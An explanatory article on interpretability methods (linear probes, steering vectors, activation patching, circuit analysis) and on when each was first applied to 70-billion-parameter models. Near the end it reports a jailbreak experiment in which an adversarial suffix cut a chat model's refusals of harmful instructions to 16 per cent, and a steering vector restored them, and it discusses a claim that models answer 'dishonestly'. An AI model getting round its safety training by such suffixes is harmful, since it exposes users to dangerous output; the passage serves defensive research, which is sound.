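# Why probes and steering vectors were applied to large language models before circuit analysis

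## What probes, steering vectors and circuits are

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Anyone with a language model's files can record every number it computes while processing a sentence, but it is hard to work out what those numbers mean. Two families of methods have dominated this work. Researchers using linear probes and steering vectors start from a concept, such as truthfulness, and look for a direction in the model's internal numbers that is associated with it. In circuit analysis, they start from the model's parts and work out which ones produce some behaviour, and how. During 2023 probes and steering vectors spread to models with about 70 billion parameters, while the best-known circuits came from models hundreds of times smaller. The size and cause of that gap depend partly on what the terms mean.

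### The parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Given "The capital of France is", a competent model puts most of the probability on "Paris".

What lies between is a stack of layers, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described in terms that later circuit work took over. Each token first becomes a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds in a small model and can reach tens of thousands in a large one. That vector is the beginning of the residual stream, a running total at each token position to which every later part of the model adds its output. A layer contains attention heads and an MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron). The heads move information between positions: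 a head can copy something about "France" to the position of "is", where the next word has to come out. The MLP layer works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, simple units that each take a weighted sum of the stream and pass it through a non-linear function. If $x_\ell$ is the stream at some position as it enters layer $\ell$, then

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \sum_h a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell$$

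with $a_{\ell,h}$ the output of head $h$ and $m_\ell$ the output of the MLP layer. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

A model's parameters are the weights set during training, which then stay fixed. Its activations, such as $x_\ell$, are the numbers it computes for each text. A "seventy billion" model has seventy billion parameters. Probes, steering vectors and most circuit experiments work on activations and leave the parameters unchanged.

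### One sentence, examined in three ways

A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the name in a study of image-recognition networks. For an activation $h$, the probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, which gives a probability for each label. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$ and leaves the network unchanged, which is why Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers.

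For the capital-city sentence, a researcher might record the residual stream at the word "France" and at the names of a couple of hundred other countries, then train a probe to predict each country's continent. Predicting the capital is harder because almost every country has a different one, so an ordinary classifier could not generalise to new countries. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) avoids this problem for other kinds of fact by using probes that map the activation at the subject's last token to the vector that the model uses to score the answer. A probe fitted on some subjects can then be tested on new ones. On a scale where 1 means that the right answer always ranked first, these probes averaged 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films at the best layer. The answer is therefore often present in linear form, but not always. In *Linearity of Relation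 Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), a linear function reproduced the model's own answer more than 60 per cent of the time for almost half of the relations, and some of the rest seem to need a non-linear method.

A probe's accuracy does not show whether the model uses the information. In an early experiment, Alain and Bengio attached probes to a digit-recognition network before training it, and the random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8 per cent to 2. The network had not learned anything yet, so it can hardly have been using what the probes found.

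To use a steering vector is to change activations instead of measuring them. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built theirs from pairs of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", took the difference between the two activations at a chosen layer, and added it, multiplied by a coefficient $c$, to the stream while the model processed some other text:

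$$h \leftarrow h + c\,(h_+ - h_-)$$

Adding a steering vector for weddings at the best layer made GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, write about weddings more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent without it. The vector was computed by subtraction, which needs only two short runs of the model. The term "steering vector" is older than this method. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) used it for vectors found by running a separate optimisation for each sentence.

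To get a vector for capitals, one could average the activations over many prompts that call for a capital and subtract the average over ordinary text, as in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023). Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) did something similar with GPT-2 Medium in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They took the vector that one MLP layer had added to the residual stream at the point where "Poland" turned into "Warsaw". They then replaced the MLP outputs of layers 18 to 23 with this vector while the model processed a nonsense string of repeated words that included "China", and "Beijing" became the model's top prediction. Across the full set of countries, the right city came first in only 21.3 per cent of cases, and the vector had no real effect in about 37 per cent. The vector therefore sometimes causes the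 model to name the right capital, but it remains unclear why combining it with "China" gives "Beijing" and what led the MLP layer to produce it on the Polish prompt.

Researchers trace that computation with another kind of intervention, activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some activations during one run with stored activations from a run on a different input, and observing the effect on the output. It is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), one run processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and another "The Colosseum is in". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry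 the difference between the prompts. If nothing changes, the difference lay elsewhere or in several places at once, and the researcher tries the next layer or position.

Researchers make many such swaps in the hope of finding a circuit. They treat the model as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and an edge wherever the output of one reaches another. A circuit is a subgraph that accounts for a particular behaviour. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls a circuit faithful if the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is removed.

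Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, worked out much of the circuit for this sentence. They mainly studied GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters and 144 attention heads. They wrote 225 prompts, 15 phrasings for each of 15 countries, and replaced each head's output with its average over the whole set, which obscures which country the prompt names. Two heads mattered most. One, in layer 9, attends mainly to the country's name and copies it to the final position, and its weights already turn some countries into their capitals. The other, in layer 10, acts as an amplifier. The MLP layer that follows the first head weakens the output of most of that head's neighbours and slightly strengthens the head's own. A deep MLP layer then adds a component that moves the residual stream towards "Paris".

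The circuit is a sequence of steps, which neither the probe nor the steering vector provides, but its scope is narrow. The steps begin three-quarters of the way up the model, and the layer-9 head is specific to prompts about countries. Lv and colleagues found the same general pattern for products and their developers, and in models up to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. However, the circuit would not help someone find out whether a model is lying, which is the kind of property that people usually train probes to detect.

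### Top-down and bottom-up

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) describes work that starts from concepts as top-down and work on circuits as bottom-up. The contrast comes from a debate in cognitive neuroscience. The "Sherringtonian" view explains cognition by the connections between individual neurons. The "Hopfieldian" view explains it by the activity of whole populations of neurons, understood as movement through a space of representations, and treats the wiring as secondary. Representation engineering, the paper's name for reading and changing concepts through directions in activations, applies the Hopfieldian view to language models.

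They gave two reasons for preferring it. Finding a circuit took a lot of manual effort, and they thought circuits were unlikely to fully explain a network even in principle, because networks with residual connections keep working surprisingly well after entire layers are removed. The first reason is hard to dispute for 2023, but the second seems too strong. Tolerance of damage suggests that a network has more than one route to an answer, and a circuit can include more than one route. Having several routes does make circuits harder to find, since patching one part at a time can miss a part if another can do the same job.

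In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction without referring to neuroscience. They define reverse engineering as finding the roles of given components, and concept-based interpretability as finding components for given roles. They count both as mechanistic interpretability, though other writers use that label only for work on circuits.

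Some studies combine these approaches. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues gave models lists of worked examples, such as countries with their capitals, and used activation patching, a bottom-up method, to find the heads that carried information about the task. They then steered the models by adding up the average outputs of those heads and inserting the sum into the stream as a vector. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, they used 100 of the 5,120 heads. The vector raised average accuracy on six tasks, including country–capital, from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent on prompts with no worked examples. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Marks and Tegmark also combined methods, locating representations of truth in LLaMA-2 by patching and then studying them with probes.

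### Superposition

The difference between a direction and a component matters more because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues note the same of attention heads. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that runs across many neurons. Neurons also have to share the dimensions of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1.

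A small example shows why this hurts circuits more than probes. Suppose an activation has two neurons and must represent three countries. Let France be $(1, 0)$, Poland $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and China $(-0.5, -0.87)$, three arrows at 120 degrees to one another. The first neuron responds to all three countries and gives the same value for Poland and China. The second responds only to Poland and China. A circuit with these neurons as nodes would have edges that carry a mixture of countries, and no label would fit.

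Detecting Poland with a probe is easier. With weights $(-0.5, 0.87)$, the probe returns about 1 for Poland and about −0.5 for France or China, so a threshold at zero separates them. It still works when France and Poland are both present and their arrows add up. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the probe returns zero, so the scheme depends on few concepts being active at once. A researcher can build the probe without working out what either neuron does, but must think of Poland beforehand and collect examples. The probe would not reveal that the neurons also represent China.

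Circuit researchers therefore needed better units than neurons. Sparse autoencoders, and the replacement models that grew out of related techniques, were later attempts to provide such units.

### Three standards of application

Applying a method to a 70-billion-parameter model can mean only that researchers ran it and got a result, such as a probe with a certain accuracy. It can also mean that they confirmed the result by changing the activation and seeing the behaviour change with it, or that they explained the behaviour from input to output as a series of steps that one can check. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers usually rank layers or heads by how well a probe can decode a property from them, then try to confirm the result by patching or ablating the best candidates.

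Whether a paper counts as a study of very large models can depend on whether one goes by the models it took readings from or the models in which it confirmed them by intervening. Merullo and colleagues read off the most likely next token at each layer in models up to the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, using the model's own output matrix instead of a trained probe. For the intervention with the Polish vector, they concentrated on GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model, because working out how to intervene took manual analysis. When they tried the intervention in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the effect on capitals was weaker.

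Todd and colleagues intervened on a model with 70 billion parameters, but their vectors lost most of their effect when inserted in late layers. They took this as a sign that the vectors trigger further non-linear computation downstream, which still had to be traced.

Which family came first at 70 billion parameters therefore depends on the standard. A probe cannot meet the third standard, a full account from input to output, at any size, because it only produces a measurement. A circuit analysis that falls short of that standard is incomplete, so comparing the date a probe was run with the date a circuit was finished compares two different achievements. A partial circuit analysis of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, appeared in July 2023, three months before the best-known probing papers on models of that size. It counts as the earlier work if running the method and intervening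 on the model are enough, but it doesn't qualify if a full account is required.

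## The dated record: which method was applied to which size of model, and when

At the end of 2022, before the Chinchilla study, one paper applied probes and another applied tools from circuit research to models about as large as Chinchilla or larger. Both papers are less well known than those of 2023, but including them changes the order of events in the record.

### Probing before 2023

Alain and Bengio introduced probing on image classifiers in 2016, and researchers soon applied it to language. For several years, the model they probed most often was BERT, which Google released in late 2018 with about 340 million parameters in its larger version. They wanted to know how much grammar it had learned. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) found a linear transformation of BERT's activations that made the distance between two words approximate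 their distance in the sentence's parse tree, which recovered much of the tree. BERT was among the largest language models that an outsider could download in early 2019, so researchers were already probing near the top of the available range four years before Llama 2.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) is an obvious candidate for the first use of a probe on a model of more than 50 billion parameters. Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were correct, they put the question in the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". They then added a value head, an extra output that returns a probability at the last token of the question. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates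 from 2013, the value head returned an 18 per cent probability of "I know". The probability rose to 78 per cent when they put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

Kadavath and colleagues trained the value head, which resembles a probe, together with the entire model. That training can add information to the activations, so the result is about fine-tuning and can't be used to date the first probe on a model of this size.

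That date is probably November 2022, when Le Scao and colleagues presented their 176-billion-parameter multilingual model in *BLOOM*. They computed one pooled activation per sentence at each layer and trained a logistic regression on it to detect a grammatical feature, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. They did this for 17 languages and compared the full model with a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the same family, random guessing, and classifiers that only counted words or strings of characters.

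The results were unimpressive. On a scale where 1 is perfect, both models averaged 0.57 for English, and guessing scored 0.43. The smaller model did better than the larger one in 15 of the 17 languages. In Chinese the larger model scored 0.50, below the 0.55 for guessing, and in Bengali one of the counting methods easily beat both models. These figures are averages over all layers, so they could hide a few informative layers among many poor ones. Le Scao and colleagues left the layer-by-layer analysis to later work. They also revised the paper after November 2022, so the probing section may date from somewhat later than the first version. Still, the paper applied ordinary linear probing to a model two and a half times the size of Chinchilla.

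### Circuit tools before Chinchilla

In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, an analysis of induction heads in 34 transformers that included more than 50,000 removals of single attention heads. When a token A that was earlier followed by B appears again, an induction head attends to B and makes it more likely to be predicted next. It depends on another head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token to the position after it. The two heads form a circuit, and in two-layer models without MLP layers the team could work out from the weights how it operates.

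In larger models the weights were much harder to analyse, so Olsson and colleagues used a test of behaviour instead. They fed the model a repeated string of random tokens, and counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the right earlier token and raised that token's score. This test works on a model of any size, and the largest model in their study had about 13 billion parameters, according to Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*. Olsson and colleagues wanted to establish that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's growing ability to predict a text as it sees more of it. They rated their own evidence for this as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational in large ones. It would therefore be misleading to cite 13 billion parameters as the size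 at which they had analysed the circuit, since the figure refers only to the behavioural test.

Bansal and colleagues then took the same test to OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta had made available, and published in December 2022. They also wanted to know which parts of the model matter when it learns a task from examples in the prompt. OPT-66B has 64 layers with 72 heads each, 4,608 in all, and removing each head in turn and rerunning the tasks was not feasible. They estimated the effect of removal from a gradient instead. If $A_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on the correct answer, the importance of the head is

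$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|A_h^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_h}\right|$$

Setting $A_h$ to zero changes the loss by roughly the quantity between the bars, so removing a head with a low score should do little harm. One forward and one backward pass over the data give the scores for all heads. There are only 64 MLP layers, so the researchers removed each one and measured the drop in accuracy directly.

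They then actually removed heads, 10 per cent at a time, starting with the least important. Average accuracy over 14 tasks barely changed until about 70 per cent of the heads were gone. Only about 20 per cent of the MLP layers could be removed without much loss of accuracy when the prompt contained no examples, and about 10 per cent when it did. Removing 70 per cent of the heads and 20 per cent of the MLP layers together lowered accuracy without examples by 5 percentage points. A small set of heads passed both parts of the induction test, and these overlapped with the heads that mattered for the tasks.

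Seven months before the Chinchilla study, Bansal and colleagues ranked the components of a 66-billion-parameter model by importance, and the scores held up under intervention. They didn't identify a circuit, because they didn't trace which head feeds which. The overlap between the important heads and the induction heads also doesn't show that induction behaviour is what makes a head useful.

The best-known circuit at the time came from GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. In November 2022, Wang and colleagues described how the model predicts which of two names should end a sentence. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 is about 600 times larger.

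*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, May 2023) studied a model between these sizes, Alpaca, which a Stanford group had made by training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to follow instructions. The task was to say whether a price lies between two bounds. The researchers guessed that the model checks the lower bound, checks the upper bound and combines the two answers. They then searched for directions in the activations that held each of the two intermediate answers, swapped those parts of the activations between prompts, and checked whether the output changed as the guess predicted. It did in most cases. The method is hard to place in either family. It starts from a hypothesis and looks for directions, as top-down work does, but it tests a sequence of steps and does not identify which heads carry them out.

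In July 2023, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*. They identified the parts near the end of a circuit for answering multiple-choice questions and confirmed their role by patching, but could only partly explain what the most important attention heads respond to.

### The October 2023 papers in their first versions

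The first version of *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reported a direction for truth in LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-2-13B only. A later revision added the 70-billion-parameter results that people associate with the paper. Most citations of a revised preprint keep the original date, but this paper isn't evidence of what anyone had done at that size by October 2023.

Three other papers applied these methods to models with 70 billion parameters. The first version of *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) included linear probes on Llama 2 70B, trained to predict where a place is or when an event happened. The first version of the paper by Zou and colleagues included a direction for truthfulness in the 70-billion-parameter chat model. Both results came from reading the model's activations, whereas the function vectors of Todd and colleagues changed the answers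 of a model this size.

In June 2024, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues used an automatic search to extract circuits from the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama (*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*). Anthropic published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025, and its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 described steering experiments on that model. Anthropic has not disclosed the size of either model, so we can no longer tell from parameter counts which family of methods has been applied to the larger model.

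### The table

The last column gives the standard of application each work met. "Run" means a reading, "intervention" means a result confirmed by changing activations or removing parts, and "account" means an explanation from input to output. If a work covers several models, the entry applies to the size shown.

| Date | Work | Method | Model | Parameters | Standard met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
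| Oct 2016 | Alain and Bengio | Linear probes | Image classifiers | Tens of millions | Run |
| 2019 | Hewitt and Manning | Linear probe for syntax | BERT-large | 340 million | Run |
| Mar 2022 | Olsson and colleagues | Test for induction heads | Largest of 34 transformers | About 13 billion | Run (account in two-layer models) |
| Jul 2022 | Kadavath and colleagues | Value head with fine-tuning | Anthropic model | 52 billion | None: not a probe |
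| Nov 2022 | Wang and colleagues | Circuit analysis by patching | GPT-2 small | 117 million | Account |
| Nov 2022 | Le Scao and colleagues | Linear probes for grammar | BLOOM | 176 billion | Run |
| Dec 2022 | Bansal and colleagues | Scoring and removal of heads | OPT-66B | 66 billion | Intervention |
| May 2023 | Wu and colleagues | Search for an algorithm's variables | Alpaca | 7 billion | Intervention, with an account that names no components |
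| Jul 2023 | Lieberum and colleagues | Circuit analysis by patching | Chinchilla | 70 billion | Intervention, partial account |
| Oct 2023 | Zou and colleagues | Direction for truthfulness | LLaMA-2-Chat | 70 billion | Run |
| Oct 2023 | Gurnee and Tegmark | Linear probes for place and time | Llama 2 | 70 billion | Run |
| Oct 2023 | Marks and Tegmark | Linear probes for truth | LLaMA, Llama 2 | 13 billion | Intervention |
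| Oct 2023 | Todd and colleagues | Function vectors | Llama 2 | 70 billion | Intervention |
| Jun 2024 | Bhaskar and colleagues | Automatic circuit search | CodeLlama | 13 billion | Intervention |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic | Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Undisclosed | Partial account, one prompt at a time |
| Sep 2025 | Anthropic | Steering | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Undisclosed | Intervention |

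### How long each model waited

Researchers outside the companies that train large language models can apply these methods only to models whose weights are available, so part of the gap might be due to when suitable models were released. For five widely used model families, the table below gives the number of months from the release of the weights to the earliest recorded work of each kind. A dash means that no such work is on record. Every figure is an upper limit, because finding an overlooked paper could only lower it.

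| Weights | Release | First probe or steering vector | First circuit or account of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (117 million) | Feb 2019 | May 2022 (39) | Nov 2022 (45) |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | Jun 2021 | Dec 2022 (18) | – |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | Feb 2022 | Oct 2023 (20) | – |
| LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) | Feb 2023 | Jun 2023 (4), at 7 billion | May 2023 (3), at 7 billion |
| Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion) | Jul 2023 | Oct 2023 (3), at 70 billion | Mar 2024 (8), at 7 billion |

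In the third column, the GPT-2 entry is the 2022 paper on latent steering vectors. The 39 months listed for it is surely too long, since GPT-2 was popular with people who study representations. The GPT-J entry is *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, in which Burns and colleagues (2022) looked for a direction for truth without using labels. The GPT-NeoX entry is the paper by Todd and colleagues, and the LLaMA entry is *Inference-Time Intervention*, in which Li and colleagues (2023) steered the model towards truthful answers. The entries in the last column are Wang and colleagues for GPT-2, Wu and colleagues for LLaMA, and Lv and colleagues' work on capital cities for Llama 2.

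The time between a model's release and its first study shrank from years to months in both columns. Circuit researchers were not generally slow to start using new models. Wu and colleagues were working on a descendant of LLaMA within three months of LLaMA's release, slightly ahead of the steering work. The difference was in the size of model people chose within a family. The first probing work on Llama 2 used the 70-billion-parameter version, while the first circuit work used the 7-billion-parameter version, even though anyone who could download one could download the other.

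Model availability explains part of the 2022 record. Outside groups that wanted to study a very large model then had few choices, chiefly OPT-66B and BLOOM. Researchers applied circuit tools to OPT-66B about half a year after its release, and probes to BLOOM four months after its release. Chinchilla can't be compared this way because DeepMind never released it; Lieberum and colleagues had access because they worked there.

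### What the dates support

Whether probes or circuit analysis reached the scale of 70 billion parameters first depends on what counts as a result. If a measurement without intervention is enough, probes came first by about a month, with BLOOM in November 2022 and OPT-66B in December, though BLOOM's revision history makes even that order uncertain. If the result must hold up under intervention, circuit analysis came first. Bansal and colleagues had such a result at 66 billion parameters ten months before Todd and colleagues steered Llama 2 70B, and the Chinchilla study came three months before the Llama 2 work. Neither standard supports the usual account that circuit analysis reached this scale much later than probes.

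No entry in the table meets the third standard, a complete account of a behaviour in a model of known size near 70 billion parameters. The closest is the set of attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which came 17 months after the October 2023 probes and is only partial. A probe cannot provide such an account, so the 17 months do not measure how far one family of methods trailed the other.

Probing and steering were also applied to large models more often than circuit analysis was, which a list of first dates tends to hide. Three separate groups published probing or steering results on Llama 2 70B in a single month, about three months after its release. Circuit analysis had one study, of Chinchilla, by employees of the company that owned the model. In it, Lieberum and colleagues described existing circuit analyses as confined to small models far from the state of the art. This sample is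 small and leans towards papers that other people cite, but the contrast is large enough that a few missing papers would not remove it.

Missing papers are a bigger problem for the record on circuit analysis than for the record on probes. A failed probe still produces a number, which can appear in a table next to the successful ones, as the Chinese result for BLOOM did. A failed circuit analysis may leave nothing to publish, so the record probably understates how often people tried it on large models. The record also omits companies' unpublished work on their own models. Anthropic had a 52-billion-parameter model by July 2022, and Olsson and colleagues, who worked there, had written that their ultimate goal was to reverse-engineer frontier language models. It is not public whether anyone at the company tried to trace a circuit in that model, or how far they got.

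## The 2023 probing and steering experiments on 70-billion-parameter models

The three groups that worked on Llama 2 70B in October 2023 also ran smaller versions of Llama 2, as did Marks and Tegmark in their later revision, so readers can see what the extra parameters changed. The three groups' papers were revised too, and some of their current figures may differ from those of October 2023.

### Reading a map from the residual stream

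Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether language models have anything like a model of the world by trying to extract a map from them. They collected the names, latitudes and longitudes of 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. For time, they used the death years of 37,539 historical figures, the release dates of 31,321 songs, films and books, and the publication dates of 28,389 headlines from the New York Times.

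They ran each name through the model and saved the residual stream at the last token of the name, at every layer. By the last token of "Caspian Sea" the model has processed the whole name, so anything it has retrieved about the place could be there. The stream of the 70-billion-parameter model has 8,192 dimensions. For each layer, the world dataset therefore gives a matrix $A$ with one row per place and 8,192 columns, and a second matrix $Y$ holds the true coordinates. The probe is a matrix of weights $W$ that turns the first into an estimate of the second. They fitted it by ridge regression:

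$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions, and the second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training data. Cross-validation sets $\lambda$, the balance between the two terms. The expression on the right gives the solution without iterative training. For places, $W$ has 16,384 weights, two for each dimension of the stream.

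Gurnee and Tegmark scored the probes on names they had kept out of the fitting. Their measure, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. These are the results at 60 per cent of the model's depth:

| Dataset | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
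| United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

The 7-billion-parameter model yields a good world map, and the 70-billion-parameter model improves it only slightly. The gains are larger for headlines and for New York, where the dataset includes many schools, bridges and housing projects that few people have heard of. A larger model probably encodes more information about such places, so the probe can recover more.

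Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network of 256 neurons hardly helped. At 70 billion parameters, the change raised the world score to 0.926 and lowered the New York score to 0.312. The information therefore seems to be available in linear form. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude before giving a place's name made almost no difference to the probe's readings, but putting ten random tokens before the name made them noticeably worse.

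Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the model stores coordinates or only which country each place is in. If the model had only a separate direction for each country, a probe trained on thousands of labelled places could still produce a good map by learning the latitude and longitude that go with each direction. The coordinates would then be in the probe and not in the model. They therefore left out one whole country at a time, trained the probe on the rest, and looked at where it put the missing places.

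The probes were scored by proximity error. For Lyon, this is the share of other places that the probe puts closer to Lyon's real location than it puts Lyon itself. Random predictions give an error of 0.5. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the average error for places around the world was 0.071 when the probe had been trained on other places in the same country and 0.164 when it had not. For New York, leaving a borough out of the training data raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to random. For death years, leaving out a century raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119.

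The missing countries tended to appear in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own spatial coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They conceded that a hierarchy of regional features that cross national borders could give the same result.

To test whether a model uses information about space and time, Gurnee and Tegmark studied the smallest model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They found a single neuron whose activation follows the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts saying that a particular work was written in "19", held the neuron at a series of fixed values, and saw the predicted decade change. For comparison, they used nine other neurons from the same layer. They did not repeat the intervention on the 70-billion-parameter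 model, which produced the best-known map, so nobody had shown that the map affects that model's output.

### Linear artificial tomography

Unlike coordinates, which come with labels, a concept such as honesty has no agreed scale. Zou and colleagues proposed a three-step method for finding a direction for such concepts with few or no labels. They called it linear artificial tomography, after brain scanning.

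The first step is to design the stimuli. For truthfulness, each stimulus is a question with a possible answer, placed in a template that asks the model to consider how much truthfulness the text contains. The template ends where the model would give its judgment. In a test on the concept of utility (how good or bad a situation is for the person in it), accuracy fell sharply when the researchers gave the model the scenarios without a template. To study a behavior such as lying, they instead gave a chat model one instruction to be honest and another to be dishonest, and paired each with the same text as its response.

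The second step is to record the activation at the last token of the template, where the model is about to name an amount, or, for lying, at every token of the response.

The third step turns these activations into a direction. The researchers pair up the stimuli, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and use principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences vary most. If the texts in each pair are alike except for their truthfulness, that direction should correspond to truthfulness. Zou and colleagues call it the reading vector, $v$, and score a new text with activation $h$ by the dot product $h^\top v$. Between 5 and 128 stimuli were usually enough.

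The researchers described their use of principal component analysis as unsupervised, which is nearly right. They did use a small number of labelled examples, 25 in one case, to choose the best layer and to determine which end of the direction meant "true". Principal component analysis can't determine the second, because $v$ and $-v$ fit the differences equally well.

Their main test at 70 billion parameters used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the version they chose, each question has several possible answers and only one is right. The standard scoring method selects the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as text. Zou and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. In one, they prompted the model to rate each answer's truthfulness with one of seven phrases, then converted the phrases' probabilities into a number. In the other,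 they ignored the model's output and chose the answer with the highest score on the reading vector. They built that vector three times, each from a different set of stimuli: 50 questions from a school science test, 5 examples written by the 13-billion-parameter chat model, and 6 sample questions from TruthfulQA's instructions, each with a generated false answer. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

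| LLaMA-2-Chat | Standard | Prompted rating | Reading vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0 to 58.9 |
| 13 billion | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6 to 54.2 |
| 70 billion | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9 to 69.8 |

The reading vector more than doubled the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy compared with the standard score, but most of that gain was possible without looking inside the model. Asking the model to rate the answers added 29.3 percentage points, and the reading vector added another 6.7 to 10.6. At 13 billion parameters, one of the three vectors did slightly worse than asking for ratings. The reading vector helped most at 7 billion, where the model's ratings were almost useless but its activations still separated many true answers from false ones.

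Because the larger model's activations distinguish true answers much better than its standard score does, Zou and colleagues argued that the model often knows the truth and gives a different answer, which they called dishonesty. That word seems too strong for this test. The standard score measures which answer is the most probable text, and a popular misconception can be probable text without any intent to deceive. The experiment does establish that the activations carry information about correctness that the standard score misses.

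### The arithmetic of steering

Reading truthfulness from a 70-billion-parameter model did not change the model's output. To change it, Zou and colleagues gave three operations on an activation $R$ and a direction $v$. The first adds $v$ to $R$, as Turner and colleagues had done with their vector for weddings. The second adds or subtracts $v$, pushing $R$ further in whichever direction it already points along $v$. The third projects $v$ out, which removes the part of $R$ that lies along $v$.

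In a two-dimensional example, the vector $v = (1, 2)$ stands for harmfulness. A harmful request gives the activation $(3, 1)$, whose reading is $3 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 5$, and a harmless request gives $(-4, -3)$, whose reading is $-10$.

| Operation | Formula | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $R$ | $(3, 1)$, reading 5 | $(-4, -3)$, reading −10 |
| Add | $R + v$ | $(4, 3)$, reading 10 | $(-3, -1)$, reading −5 |
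| Add conditionally | $R + \mathrm{sign}(R^\top v)\,v$ | $(4, 3)$, reading 10 | $(-5, -5)$, reading −15 |
| Project out | $R - \frac{R^\top v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v$ | $(2, -1)$, reading 0 | $(-2, 1)$, reading 0 |

Plain addition makes both the harmful and the harmless request look more harmful, so a model that refuses harmful requests may start to refuse harmless ones. Conditional addition moves the two requests apart. Projection makes them indistinguishable along $v$, which helps test whether the model depends on that direction.

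Zou and colleagues tested plain and conditional addition on Vicuna-13B, a chat model descended from LLaMA. They built a harmfulness vector from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions, then tested the model on 500 new ones, half of them harmful. When they attached a nonsense string designed to defeat its safety training, the model refused only 16 per cent of the harmful instructions. Plain addition of the vector raised this to 81 per cent, and conditional addition to 83. Without the attack, the model followed 94 per cent of the harmless instructions when no vector was added, 86 per cent with plain addition and 88 per cent with conditional addition. Conditional addition was two points better on both measures, a smaller advantage than the toy example might suggest.

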